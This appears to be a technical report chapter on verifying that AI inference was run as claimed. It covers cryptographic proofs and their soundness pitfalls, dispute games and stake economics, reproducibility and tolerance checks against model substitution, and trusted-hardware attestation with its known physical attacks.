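A proof covers a set of equations, which cryptographers call a circuit. If an equation is missing, the company can choose a value that the circuit should have fixed. In the square-root check described earlier, the proof must show that 4² ≤ 22 < 5². If the programmer forgets the second comparison, the company can supply 1 instead of 4, because 1² is also at most 22. Every proof that uses the correct values still passes, so ordinary testing would not reveal the mistake.

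Numbers that wrap round the field's prime cause similar errors. Solberg found gaps in Sable's protection against this and closed them with two more lookups per layer. Rounding can also undermine a proof. *Azkaban* (Baluta, 2026) describes an overlooked flaw in earlier systems for certifying properties of a secret network, such as treating similar people alike. The certification methods assume exact real numbers, but the proofs use rounded ones, so a system could certify a network that lacks the property. Azkaban tracks upper and lower bounds that allow for the rounding.

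The verifier can also have bugs. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to show that their slow reference verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. People will normally use a faster C++ verifier. The two agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. A bug in the prover is less dangerous for soundness because a correct verifier would reject the bad proof, though the bug could still leak the model's weights.

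Hashes need equal care. The Fiat–Shamir transform derives the insurer's random numbers from everything the company has claimed so far. Suppose a programmer leaves the result C out of the hash in the small matrix example. The company then knows that x = 2 and z = 3 before it has to choose C. It can claim

C = [[19, 20], [46, 51]]

instead of the true [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Three of the four entries are wrong, but the formula for the false matrix is 19 + 27x + z + 4xz, which is also 100 at that point, so the false result passes every time. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits found omissions of this kind in several proof libraries, and the maintainers of the major ones corrected them.

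In January 2025, the cryptographers Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that hashing everything correctly may not be enough. They attacked a standard proof system built on GKR, the method of working backwards through a computation with one sum-check after another. In simplified form, the attacker writes a program that contains the same hash function as the proof system. The program can therefore predict the random number r at which the verifier will check its output, and it outputs the pair (r, r − 1). The verifier turns a pair (a, b) into the value (1 − r)a + rb, which here is

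(1 − r)r + r(r − 1) = 0

The attacker claims that the output was (0, 0). This pair also has the value 0, so the verifier accepts.

The attack works whatever hash function the designers choose. For any program, the three cryptographers could also write another that behaves identically but lets them "prove" any output they like. The guarantee therefore depends on the program's code as well as what it computes. An attacker has to choose the program, which is harder when everyone can see that the circuit has the structure of an ordinary neural network. Designers can also block the known attack by allowing only circuits too shallow to compute the hash. This limit doesn't protect a wrapper, because the verifier inside it computes that hash by design, so outsiders need to inspect the wrapper's circuit.

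Many hash-based proof systems also rely on an unproven conjecture about error-correcting codes, and mathematicians disproved its strongest form in November 2025. The verifier in these systems opens random positions in the committed data to check that the data is close to a valid encoding, and designers used the conjecture to justify opening fewer positions. Solberg uses only proven bounds and opens 153 positions, about twice as many as it would need under the conjecture. Attestable advertises 100 bits of security, meaning that a forger would need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. But noze found that, as of August 12, 2026, the company had published neither the name of its proof system nor the number of positions its verifier opens, so outsiders could not tell whether the 100-bit figure depended on the conjecture.

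## Re-running computations and settling disputes

An insurer that has the March model, the camera image and the destination can run the model itself and see whether the answer is Mill Street, without needing a cryptographic proof. A second run takes about as much computing as the first, while the fastest recent proofs take roughly 40 to 90 times as much. But if the company says Mill Street and the insurer says High Street, a smart contract that holds the money can't run the model to find out who is right.

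### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Optimistic verification avoids most of the work by accepting every result unless someone objects. The approach comes from rollups, networks that process transactions outside Ethereum and post the results to it. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, applied it to AI models:

1. The provider runs the model on ordinary hardware, posts the result and deposits a stake.
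2. For a fixed time, the challenge period, anyone else who has deposited a stake can run the model again and dispute the result.
3. If nobody objects, the result becomes final.
4. If someone does, the contract settles the dispute and the loser forfeits its stake.

To settle a dispute, the parties look for the first step where their runs differ. Both translate the model into instructions for a simple simulated computer whose behaviour is exactly defined. They arrange the computer's memory in a Merkle tree, so a single root represents its whole state after any instruction.

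Suppose the run takes 16 steps. The parties agree on the starting state but not on the final one. The insurer posts its root for step 8 and the company agrees with it, so the error must come later. They disagree at step 12, agree at step 10 and disagree at step 11. The contract then has to execute only step 11, starting from a state both parties accept. It needs only the pieces of memory that this instruction uses, each with its Merkle path, and it compares the resulting root with the two claims. A party that stops responding loses automatically.

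Each round halves the disputed stretch, so n steps take log₂ n rounds, rounded up. A billion steps take 30 rounds, because 2³⁰ is 1,073,741,824. A model with 8 billion weights needs at least 2.4 trillion multiply-and-add steps to write 300 tokens, and 2.4 trillion steps take only 42 rounds. Base's *fault proof* specification, written for a rollup, uses the same halving search.

The simulated computer is a bottleneck. It cannot use a GPU, and the version in opML had only 4 GB of memory, too little for a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, which took up 26 GB. opML therefore splits the search into two phases. The parties first find the disputed operation, such as one matrix multiplication, using their normal hardware. They then translate only that operation into simple instructions for the simulated computer. If a model consisted of 1,024 operations of about a million instructions each, the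 first phase would take 10 rounds and the second 20. A single-phase search would also take 30 rounds, but with two phases only about a thousandth of the work runs on the slow simulated computer.

The waiting time is harder to reduce. The challenge period on Optimism, a large rollup, is seven days (Virani, *AZR*, 2026). According to *Fortytwo* (2025), this delay makes the method unsuitable for most practical applications. A customer's payment could wait a week, but a robot has to choose a route now, so the dispute can only decide afterwards who pays. Solberg's system now needs only minutes to produce a proof for a large model, which Conway and colleagues argued in 2024 could take even longer than the challenge period.

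Optimistic verification needs only one honest checker. If each of ten checkers independently has a 50% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one is honest is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The chance of an honest majority, which some other systems would need, is only 38%. The honest checker must also get an objection onto the ledger before the deadline. *Fortytwo* reports that ORA, which runs an opML service, has processed millions of inferences without a successful attack. This is weak evidence of security, because a false result that nobody checked would have gone unnoticed.

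### Two providers and a referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) builds on a different arrangement, which cryptographers call refereed delegation. The client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their answers match, she can use the result immediately. If they differ, a referee with little computing power, who may be the client herself, settles the dispute.

Verde treats a model as a list of operations. For each operation, a provider keeps a record with the type of operation, the source of its inputs, and hashes of the inputs and outputs. The providers send the referee hashes of these records, and the referee finds the first one that differs. The next step depends on the difference:

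- If the records contain different operations or connections, the referee consults the model's specification.
- If the inputs differ, the referee compares them with the committed weights or with the output of an earlier operation that both providers agreed on.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats the operation.

Repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee accepts the correct answer unless all the providers are dishonest, in which case the client gets a wrong one. Two providers in the same data centre could also fail together, so Arun and colleagues want a varied pool of providers.

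Arun and colleagues left a smart-contract referee for future work, because Ethereum contracts have no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

### How large a stake has to be

Let g be the provider's gain from a false answer that nobody detects, p the probability that an audit catches it, and S the stake. A provider who cheats gains g with probability 1 − p and loses S with probability p. Cheating does not pay if pS is greater than (1 − p)g, which means

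S > g(1 − p)/p

If the provider saves one cent per answer by running a smaller model and an auditor re-runs 1% of the answers, the stake must exceed $0.01 × 0.99/0.01, or 99 cents.

In this formula, p is the chance that a false answer is both audited and recognised as false. If the auditor re-runs 1% of the answers but recognises only half of the false ones, p is 0.5% and the stake must exceed $1.99. The provider must also be unable to withdraw the stake before the audit ends.

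The gain from cheating may be far larger than the saving on computation. If a false route record would spare the robot company $100,000 in damages after a collision, a 1% audit rate would require a stake of $9.9 million to deter it. Re-running the model for every trip that ends in a collision makes more sense. If that catches a false record 99% of the time, a stake of just over $1,010 is enough.

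### Why checkers may stop checking

If the stake deters everyone from cheating, checkers never find a false answer but still have to pay for their computers. This gives them a reason to stop checking, and if they stop, cheating becomes profitable again, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

Conway and colleagues analyse checking as a game between the provider and a checker. Let C be the cost of a check, R the reward for catching a false answer, and L the checker's loss if a false answer goes through. Checking pays only if the provider cheats with a probability above C/(R + L). They estimate that generating 1,000 tokens costs $0.001. At that cost, with a reward of $0.99 and L = 0, the threshold is about one answer in 1,000. If a provider cheats less often than that, checkers who care only about the reward have no reason to check its answers.

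The dilemma is milder for someone with money at risk. If a false answer would cost the insurer $10,000, checking is worthwhile even when the provider cheats only once in ten million answers.

To give other checkers a reason to check, Conway and colleagues adopt the attention challenge. The provider first joins the answer to its own address and posts a hash of the two on the ledger. Each checker hashes the answer with her own address and has to respond if her hash is below a threshold, which happens with a small probability q. A checker who hasn't computed the answer can't tell whether she has to respond, and she loses a deposit G if she doesn't respond when required. Checking is therefore worth its cost C even if nobody cheats, provided that qG is greater than C. If C is $0.001 and q is 0.1%, G has to be more than $1.

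Conway and colleagues put the extra cost at $0.002 per request, assuming a fee of $1 for each response. That is small, but twice their estimate for the computation itself. The remedy also works only if the answer is hard to guess. If the robot has only two possible routes, a checker can hash both without running the model, and about 99.8% of the time neither hash requires a response. A group of checkers could also run the model once and share the answer.

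TrueBit, an earlier system for outsourcing computations from Ethereum, was designed to plant deliberate errors and pay a large reward to whoever found them. A simpler option is to pay auditors whether or not they find an error.

### Why two honest runs can disagree

The search for a disputed step works only if honest runs match exactly, and on GPUs they often don't. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions can change the result:

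(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

A 32-bit number has 24 binary digits of precision, so around 100 million it can represent only multiples of 8. In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −99,999,999, but the computer rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

To compute one entry of a matrix product, a GPU may add thousands of terms, many of them in parallel. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and even the number of other requests the GPU is processing. Changing the order usually affects only the last digits of the result. But if two tokens have almost the same score, that tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that sent one model the same request 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different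 texts, even though it always picked the token with the highest score.

Such differences would lead to honest parties being penalized in a dispute. Suppose the company and the insurer both run the March model correctly but on different chips. Their hashes differ from the first rounding difference onward, so the search ends at an operation where one of them got 1 and the other got 0. The contract adds the numbers in the order its own program specifies, and one of the honest parties loses its stake.

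### Forcing identical results

One solution is to make every machine produce exactly the same digits. Conway and colleagues convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which behave like integers but make the model slightly less accurate. Where they need floating point, they use a software library that gives the same result on every machine.

Arun and colleagues keep the hardware's floating-point arithmetic and fix the order of the additions. Their library, RepOps, computes in parallel the different entries of a matrix product, which do not affect one another, but adds the terms within each entry one after another. This leaves part of the GPU idle. On an A100 GPU, inference with RepOps took 58% longer than with standard software for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 98% longer for one with 8 billion. On the older T4, the smaller model took 218% longer.

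If two providers use RepOps on A100s, a job therefore takes about 3.2 to 4 times as much computing as one ordinary run, which is still far less than a cryptographic proof takes. However, the comparison is with ordinary runs in 32-bit arithmetic, the only format that the first version of RepOps supported. Most services use 16-bit or smaller numbers, which are faster. The first version also guaranteed identical results only for models running on a single GPU.

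Gensyn, the company behind Verde, has since turned RepOps into a product called the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), introduced on March 17, 2026, according to Gensyn's *machines that predict the future*. Ortega, Decker and Boneville explain in *Introducing REE* that each run produces a receipt that ties the output to the model, the prompt and the settings. Another person can validate the receipt, which only confirms that its hashes are consistent, or verify it by rerunning the job.

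According to Gensyn's patch notes for April 20, 2026, a new version of REE cut the overhead of reproducible runs by a factor of three and could split a model with up to 72 billion weights across several GPUs. But updates can change the last digits of a result. Some receipts from older versions may fail verification in version 0.8.0, according to Gensyn's documentation, so an insurer who checks a receipt a year later may need the version that produced it. Parts of REE are proprietary, which makes it harder to inspect.

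Most likely, the reproducible operators are in use but Verde's dispute procedure is not. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) lists Verde as running on Gensyn's main network since April 2026. According to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* (2026), the network did launch that month, with a prediction market called Delphi as its first application, but the roadmap on the same page still listed auditable training and oracle products as things to build in the third quarter. Gensyn's documentation lists REE, a messaging system and software for Delphi as its current developer tools, but no dispute procedure. It also lists none of the company's official groups for distributed training as running.

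In Delphi, people bet on future events and an AI model decides who was right. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reports that the model's weights are fixed in advance and that anyone can repeat its reasoning with REE. Getting the same verdict again doesn't show that it was correct.

### Accepting results that are close

The alternative is to set a limit on acceptable differences and let providers use their normal software. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. Rounding affects small activations most, because they are often what remains after large numbers cancel out, as in the example with 100,000,000. TOPLOC therefore uses only the 128 largest activations in the last layer, once every 32 tokens. The provider encodes their positions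 and values in 258 bytes. The checker then runs the model once over the finished text and compares the results. Checking is faster than generating the text because the GPU can process all the tokens together.

Each activation has an exponent, which gives its approximate size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The checker rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much. At most 28 exponents differed in honest runs on different GPUs and software. At least 67 differed when the provider secretly added an instruction to the prompt, even if it was only to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when the provider used a different model. The method also detected when the provider used 16-bit arithmetic instead of the promised 32-bit.

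Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed substitutions in these tests. But they chose the thresholds after examining the same error measurements, so the tests don't establish how often false alarms would occur on other hardware. They also warn that the method may not reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic.

The *INTELLECT-2* project (2025) used TOPLOC when training a language model with the help of untrusted computers around the world. Checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating the text. Validators could save more work by checking only random batches, since providers didn't know which batches the validators would choose.

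A dishonest provider can exploit the shortcut that makes checking fast by having a small model write the text, then running the large model over it once to produce the expected activations. TOPLOC doesn't detect this, because it shows only that the activations match the text, not that the large model generated the text.

Karvonen and colleagues check that choice with a method called Token-DiFR. Language models often pick a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the checker start from the same random seed, they add the same noise, and over 98% of their tokens match. When a token differs, the checker measures how far the provider's token falls below the highest total in the checker's own calculation. Suppose the checker's totals are 14.20 for "Mill" and 14.19 for "High". Rounding could explain why the provider picked "High", but a gap of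 5 would be suspicious. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations. It needs fewer tokens but doesn't check how the provider picked them. The provider also has to send extra data, though 25% to 75% less than TOPLOC needs for the same accuracy.

The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. The scores cover only thresholds that would flag at most 1% of honest batches.

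| What the provider changed | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | 0.977 after 300 tokens, 1.000 after 1,000 | 0.985 after 2 tokens, 1.000 after 4 |
| 8-bit stored attention values instead of 16-bit | 0.930 after 3,000 tokens, 1.000 after 10,000 | 0.929 after 8 tokens, 0.998 after 16 |
| A different random seed | 0.998 after 100 tokens, 1.000 after 300 | Not detected |
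| Slightly more random choices (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | Not detected after 10,000 tokens | Not detected |

Token-DiFR missed the change in sampling temperature because the honest runs came from several hardware set-ups, and the differences between them hid the change. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is acceptable for monitoring a service but high for deciding whether to take away a provider's stake. An auditor who checked 10,000 honest batches would accuse the provider about 100 times. Requiring two failed checks would reduce this to about one accusation if the failures were independent. They may not be, because a provider with unusual but legitimate hardware could fail every time.

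Karvonen and colleagues also tested five public services that offered the same Llama model, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, and two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older format for the text around each prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a service differs from the reference, but not necessarily that it is cheating.

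Those tests set the services to always pick the most likely token, which removes the need for a shared seed. A dishonest provider could run the proper model for requests with that setting and a cheaper one for everything else. Ordinary traffic can be checked only if the provider reveals how it picks tokens and lets customers set the seed.

Any tolerance leaves a dishonest provider some freedom. If Mill Street and High Street have almost the same score, the robot company can report whichever suits it, and the checker will attribute the difference to rounding.

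### Checking a sample or hiding the test

*Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi et al., 2025) reduces the work of checking a computation by repeating only a random part of it. In the paper's example, a provider adds up the first ten prime numbers and gets 129. The provider enters each prime in a Bloom filter, a compact table used to check whether an item has been entered, which occasionally shows a match for one that hasn't. If the checker recomputes five of the ten primes and looks them up, it has about a 50% chance of catching a provider who made up one of them, and about a 78% chance if the provider made up two. The checker also looks up random values, in case the provider has filled the table so that everything matches.

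This check works against a lazy provider who skips steps to save money, but not against one who wants to change the result. Such a provider could compute all ten primes, enter them correctly and then report 130. To catch this, the checker has to repeat the whole job in a random share of cases. The checker has to do the same for model runs without recorded intermediate steps. The extra work grows in proportion to the share, and an even chance of catching a single false answer requires re-running half of all jobs.

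*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a test inside the customer's request. The method uses private inference, in which the provider runs the model but cannot see the prompt. The customer inserts three extra tokens at random positions and prevents them from interacting with the real prompt. A public list contains the scores the model should produce for these tokens. Because the provider cannot tell which tokens are the test, it has to process all of them properly.

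In honest runs, the returned scores differed from the expected ones by a total of at most 10.9. The smallest difference for any substitute model was 471, for one that had received one extra training step. An 8-bit version differed by at least 3,499. Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold between 15 and 20. Their honest runs varied how many requests the GPU processed together, so runs on different types of GPU might need a higher threshold.

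The provider can still leave out some tokens and hope that none of them are test tokens. With 100 real tokens and three test tokens, leaving out one at random succeeds 97% of the time but saves almost no computation. Leaving out half succeeds about 12% of the time, and the provider would have to succeed again for every token it generates.

The three extra tokens add little computation, but private inference itself is slow. Pal and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 7 billion weights, their method is about 15 times as fast as the best cryptographic proof then available. Proof systems have improved so much since then that this advantage may have disappeared. The method makes most sense for customers who want to keep their prompts secret anyway.

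### Who has to hold the weights

Anyone who re-runs a model needs its weights. Developers checking their own services have them, and anyone can get them for models with public weights. Customers of a company that keeps its weights secret cannot use opML, Verde, TOPLOC or DiFR themselves. In the scheme from Pal and colleagues, a customer needs only the list of expected scores, but a trusted party with the weights must compute that list. The scheme also assumes that the weights are public.

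The robot company could give its model to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would then be the only possible challenger, and the customer would have to trust it to check results and report any false ones. The auditor would also need the input, which includes the customer's address and images of her street. The company could instead re-run the model inside a protected chip so that the auditor never sees the weights, but the auditor would have to trust the chip.

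## Hardware that signs what it ran

The protected part of such a chip, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), isolates a program and its memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which program it is running. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE separates who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. If the robot company rented a server for its route model, Microsoft might run the machine and Intel might secure the chip, while the company kept control of its data. An insurer that distrusts the company could then rely on a signature from Intel's hardware.

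### From start-up to signature

Showing the insurer that the March model chose Mill Street takes five steps:

1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running value, mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ)), where cᵢ is component number i. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every component and their order, just as the last hash in the robot's log depends on every entry.
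2. The program runs in isolation. The processor encrypts its memory and blocks other software from reading it.
3. The program hashes the input and the route. The chip signs these two hashes, the measurement and a random number chosen by the insurer, which stops the company from reusing an old statement. Engineers call the result a quote.
4. The company sends the quote with a chain of certificates, which links the key that signed it to a key unique to that processor, and that key to Intel.
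5. The insurer checks the signatures, confirms that the processor's firmware is current, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

A computer can also do the checking before any work starts. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes early research on a design, developed with the security company Pattern Labs, in which a key server releases decryption keys only to machines that have proved they are running the approved software. If the robot company encrypted its weights this way, a machine with different software couldn't load the model.

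The measurement covers the program but not necessarily the weights, which the program loads later. If the program accepts any weights file, an operator could substitute a cheaper model without changing the measurement. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells private AI services, addresses this by arranging the weights in a Merkle tree and publishing the root. The server keeps the weights on a read-only disk and checks what it reads against that root. If the measurement includes the root, the quote identifies the model as well as the program.

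A smart contract can do the insurer's checks too. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, checking a standard Intel quote takes 4 to 5 million gas, or $12 to $15 at the illustrative prices used earlier. Amazon's Nitro system has a simpler format, but checking its signatures takes about 63 million gas, more than an Ethereum block can hold. The company doesn't have to pay this for every answer, because the program can create a signing key inside the TEE and include the public half in its quote. The contract checks the quote once and then accepts ordinary signatures from that key, at about 3,000 gas each plus the cost of the transaction.

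### Joining a processor and a GPU

Large models run mostly on GPUs, so a TEE in the processor covers only part of the work. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU. The processor runs a confidential virtual machine, a protected simulated computer with its own operating system, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The virtual machine encrypts the model and the input and places them in a shared buffer. The GPU then copies them into its own protected memory and decrypts them there. The GPU produces a separate attestation, but SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the virtual machine is the trust anchor, so the GPU's attestation gives little assurance if the processor's protection fails.

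The GPU itself runs about as fast as usual. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) traces the slowdown to the link between the virtual machine and the GPU, which handles transfers one at a time. Ordinary serving software relies on overlapping transfers with computation. On NVIDIA's B300, changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost speed in one workload, and a 30-line patch recovered up to 92% under heavy load. A new loader cut the loading time for a model with 120 billion weights from 287 seconds to 8.4.

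This explains why published slowdowns differ so much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1–3% on the B200 with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing small losses, but they also published the large ones. On an older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that throughput fell by 11.5–20.2%, and that the larger of two models reached its limit at a lower load than usual. Even with a 40% loss, each answer takes only about 1.7 times as much machine time, a small fraction of what a cryptographic proof takes.

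Very large models are harder to protect because they need many GPUs. Two terabytes of weights would fill 25 GPUs with 80 GB each, which means several servers. NVIDIA's first confidential-computing software allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. Later versions allowed several, but according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) they left the fast links between GPUs unencrypted, so someone who could tap those links might read or change the data. The newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the links, but the overhead grows with the traffic. Asad and Grunseid's low figures come from a single server. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* still described confidential computing as generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

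Some AI chips have no confidential mode. For these, Anthropic is exploring a small trusted program that decrypts the data, passes it to the chip and encrypts the results. Most of the server's software stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often without endangering the data. The trusted program accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed. The chip's memory remains exposed, so Anthropic relies on its cloud providers to guard the buildings and the software that separates virtual machines.

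### What the signature leaves out

A valid quote is evidence that a particular program ran in a genuine protected environment and produced this route from this input. Like a cryptographic proof, it does not show that the program is good.

The insurer also has to know what the measured software does, and a hash doesn't reveal that. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential machines but not the source code. Microsoft has published the source code of a layer that runs beneath its customers' software, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version matches it. The Ritual essay concludes that customers of both companies have to trust the operator.

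Anything left out of the measurement can undermine it. In an attack called BadAML, researchers used configuration tables supplied by the host machine to read and change a protected machine's memory. If the measurement omits those tables, the quote still looks normal during the attack.

The quote doesn't reveal where the machine is either. According to the essay, anyone can run Google's published firmware at home and get a quote that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found a related problem in the protocol that clients use to connect to a TEE. An attacker who controls one compromised machine can redirect a connection meant for another server, and the client still sees a valid attestation. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers tried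 seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

### Forged attestations for under $1,000

In autumn 2025, two sets of results showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge attestations using less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier estimates had put the cost at around $170,000.

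Researchers disclosed WireTap, an attack on an older Intel technology called SGX, on September 30. The attack took them less than 45 minutes. They demonstrated it on the blockchain networks Phala, Secret, Crust and Integritee. On Secret's test network, a forged attestation was enough to join and receive the network's master secret. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could decrypt data from smart contracts on Phala and Secret and fake proofs of storage on Crust. Secret Network responded that the vulnerability was Intel's and that users' data and funds were safe.

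Phala announced that it would retire its SGX machines and move to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing. But on October 28, four weeks after WireTap, many of the same researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that worked against both. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they forged TDX attestations using keys from a machine with Intel's highest trust status. They also broke the protection of applications built on Phala's software. In one test, they ran AI workloads without protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting an attestation from another computer. An insurer who received the same evidence would have accepted a route from an unprotected machine that could have been running any model.

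The researchers' forged quote also passed the check in a test version of the smart contracts from Automata, whose checking software runs on 11 blockchains. The contracts worked correctly but could not detect that someone had stolen the signing key.

Neither chipmaker plans a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both treat these physical attacks as out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said that an update to existing processors cannot solve the problem. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Many customers bought the technology so that they wouldn't have to trust whoever held the machine.

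### Why open networks have more to lose

An attacker at a data centre with armed guards and biometric locks has to get in, work on a live server, and leave unnoticed, whereas on a network that anyone may join, the attacker can buy a server and work on it at home. The network has no information about that machine except its attestation. The WireTap paper therefore recommended that networks stop accepting arbitrary participants as trusted. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response either already had other entry controls or added them.

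The damage from a compromised TEE depends on whether the network uses TEEs to check results or to protect a shared secret. Adding operators makes a false result harder to pass off, but it also makes a shared secret more likely to leak. Suppose 100 operators run the same computation, and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. To pass off a false answer, an attacker has to keep every operator from reporting the correct one, because a single different result is enough to raise the alarm. But if all 100 hold the same secret key, the attacker needs only one compromised operator to get it, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

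The delivery robot has the same weakness as an open network, because the company under suspicion keeps it in its own workshop and can take as long as it likes to attack the chip. WireTap and TEE.fail concerned server processors, so they don't show that anyone could forge statements from the robot's chip. Statements from a server in someone else's data centre would still be more convincing. Governments that want to check each other's AI development face a similar problem, because the country under inspection controls the building. *AViD Workshop 2026* considers attestations from inside such a building insufficient on their own and suggests adding outside measurements, such as power use, and enclosures that record tampering.

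Guards also can't keep out the operator, or a government that can give the operator orders. The essay warns of secret legal demands and notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. Since those letters demand records, they are weak evidence that governments force operators to sabotage TEEs. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential machines until 2025, thinks it was a mistake to try to remove the need to trust the host. In Glaze's view, the technology is useful because it makes handing over customers' data too expensive.

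### Vouching for whoever holds the machine

If safety depends on the building a machine is in, verifiers need evidence of which building that is. Amazon's Nitro attestations provide this automatically because Amazon signs them, but Nitro has no hardware memory encryption and does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Microsoft's Azure also adds its own signature. Google's confidential virtual machines had no equivalent when the essay appeared, though Google was reportedly working on one.

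Intel has published a standard for such statements, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Each processor has an identifier that appears in its quotes, and the operator signs a statement that it controls the processor with that identifier. A verifier then checks both signatures. If keys may have been stolen, the operator can reset the processor, which gives it a new identifier and invalidates the old endorsement. Smaller hosting companies could use the standard as easily as Amazon or Microsoft, so a network could accept machines from many countries. Intel had not released the necessary tools when the essay appeared, and AMD had announced nothing similar.

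The value of an endorsement depends on who gives it. The insurer would learn little if the robot company endorsed its own server, and more if a cloud provider with no interest in the lost parcel did so. Secret Network already uses this approach in part by letting machines on Azure join without individual approval. Other machines need a vote or a place on an approved list.

Proof of Cloud is meant for operators that can't or won't sign. Human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine, much as the witnesses for a transparency log confirm its root. Each processor needs its own inspection, which limits how far the scheme can grow. Under the project's charter, the register is supposed to be public and append-only, but the essay's author found no way to search it or for a smart contract to read it. More automated levels had been described but not implemented.

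An approved list of individual processors is stricter still. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or location checks. These measures make sense, but they turn an open network into one with gatekeepers. Hardware that resists physical attack and needs no one's endorsement would avoid this. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open designs for such hardware, but the essay's author expects them to take years.

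### Adding challenges and occasional proofs

Another response is to treat an attestation as provisional. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the customer accepts an attested answer within about half a second, but others can still challenge it in the kind of dispute game described earlier. The contract also requires a zero-knowledge proof in about 1% of cases, chosen at random. A provider that fails either check loses its stake. Someone who has stolen a signing key could still forge the attestation, but would risk losing money if the answer was false.

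Chan and colleagues simulated H100 GPUs, took the slowdown from NVIDIA's theoretical figures, and estimated transaction costs on a local copy of Ethereum. From these simulations and estimates, they claim 99% of the throughput of an ordinary central service, an average delay of 0.8 seconds and a cost of 7 cents per request.

These figures don't fit the paper's assumptions. If the TEE makes each run take 15% longer, throughput can reach only about 87% of normal. The paper's formula for the average delay adds 1% of the 1,200-second proving time, which is 12 seconds. Similarly, 1% of the $45 allowed for checking a proof is 45 cents, already more than six times the claimed total. The 2 cents allowed for checking an attestation would cover only a simple signature, not a full Intel quote.

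In the paper's algorithm, the contract selects 1% of batches and proves one answer from each. With 100 answers per batch, the cost of checking proofs falls to less than half a cent per answer, but the chance of checking any particular answer also falls to one in 10,000. By the earlier stake formula, the deposit would have to be about 10,000 times the gain from cheating instead of 99 times, unless challengers caught most false answers.

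Challengers may not be able to do that, because the customer encrypts the request so that only the TEE can read it, and the ledger receives only its hash. Outsiders cannot re-run a model on an input they don't have, so in practice only the customer could challenge. Honest providers also face a risk, because the proof may cover an integer version of the model that gives a different answer from the one they served. Both problems have solutions, such as sharing requests with an auditor and serving the integer model, and proofs take much less computation than when the paper appeared. But the paper hasn't shown that the combination works on real hardware.

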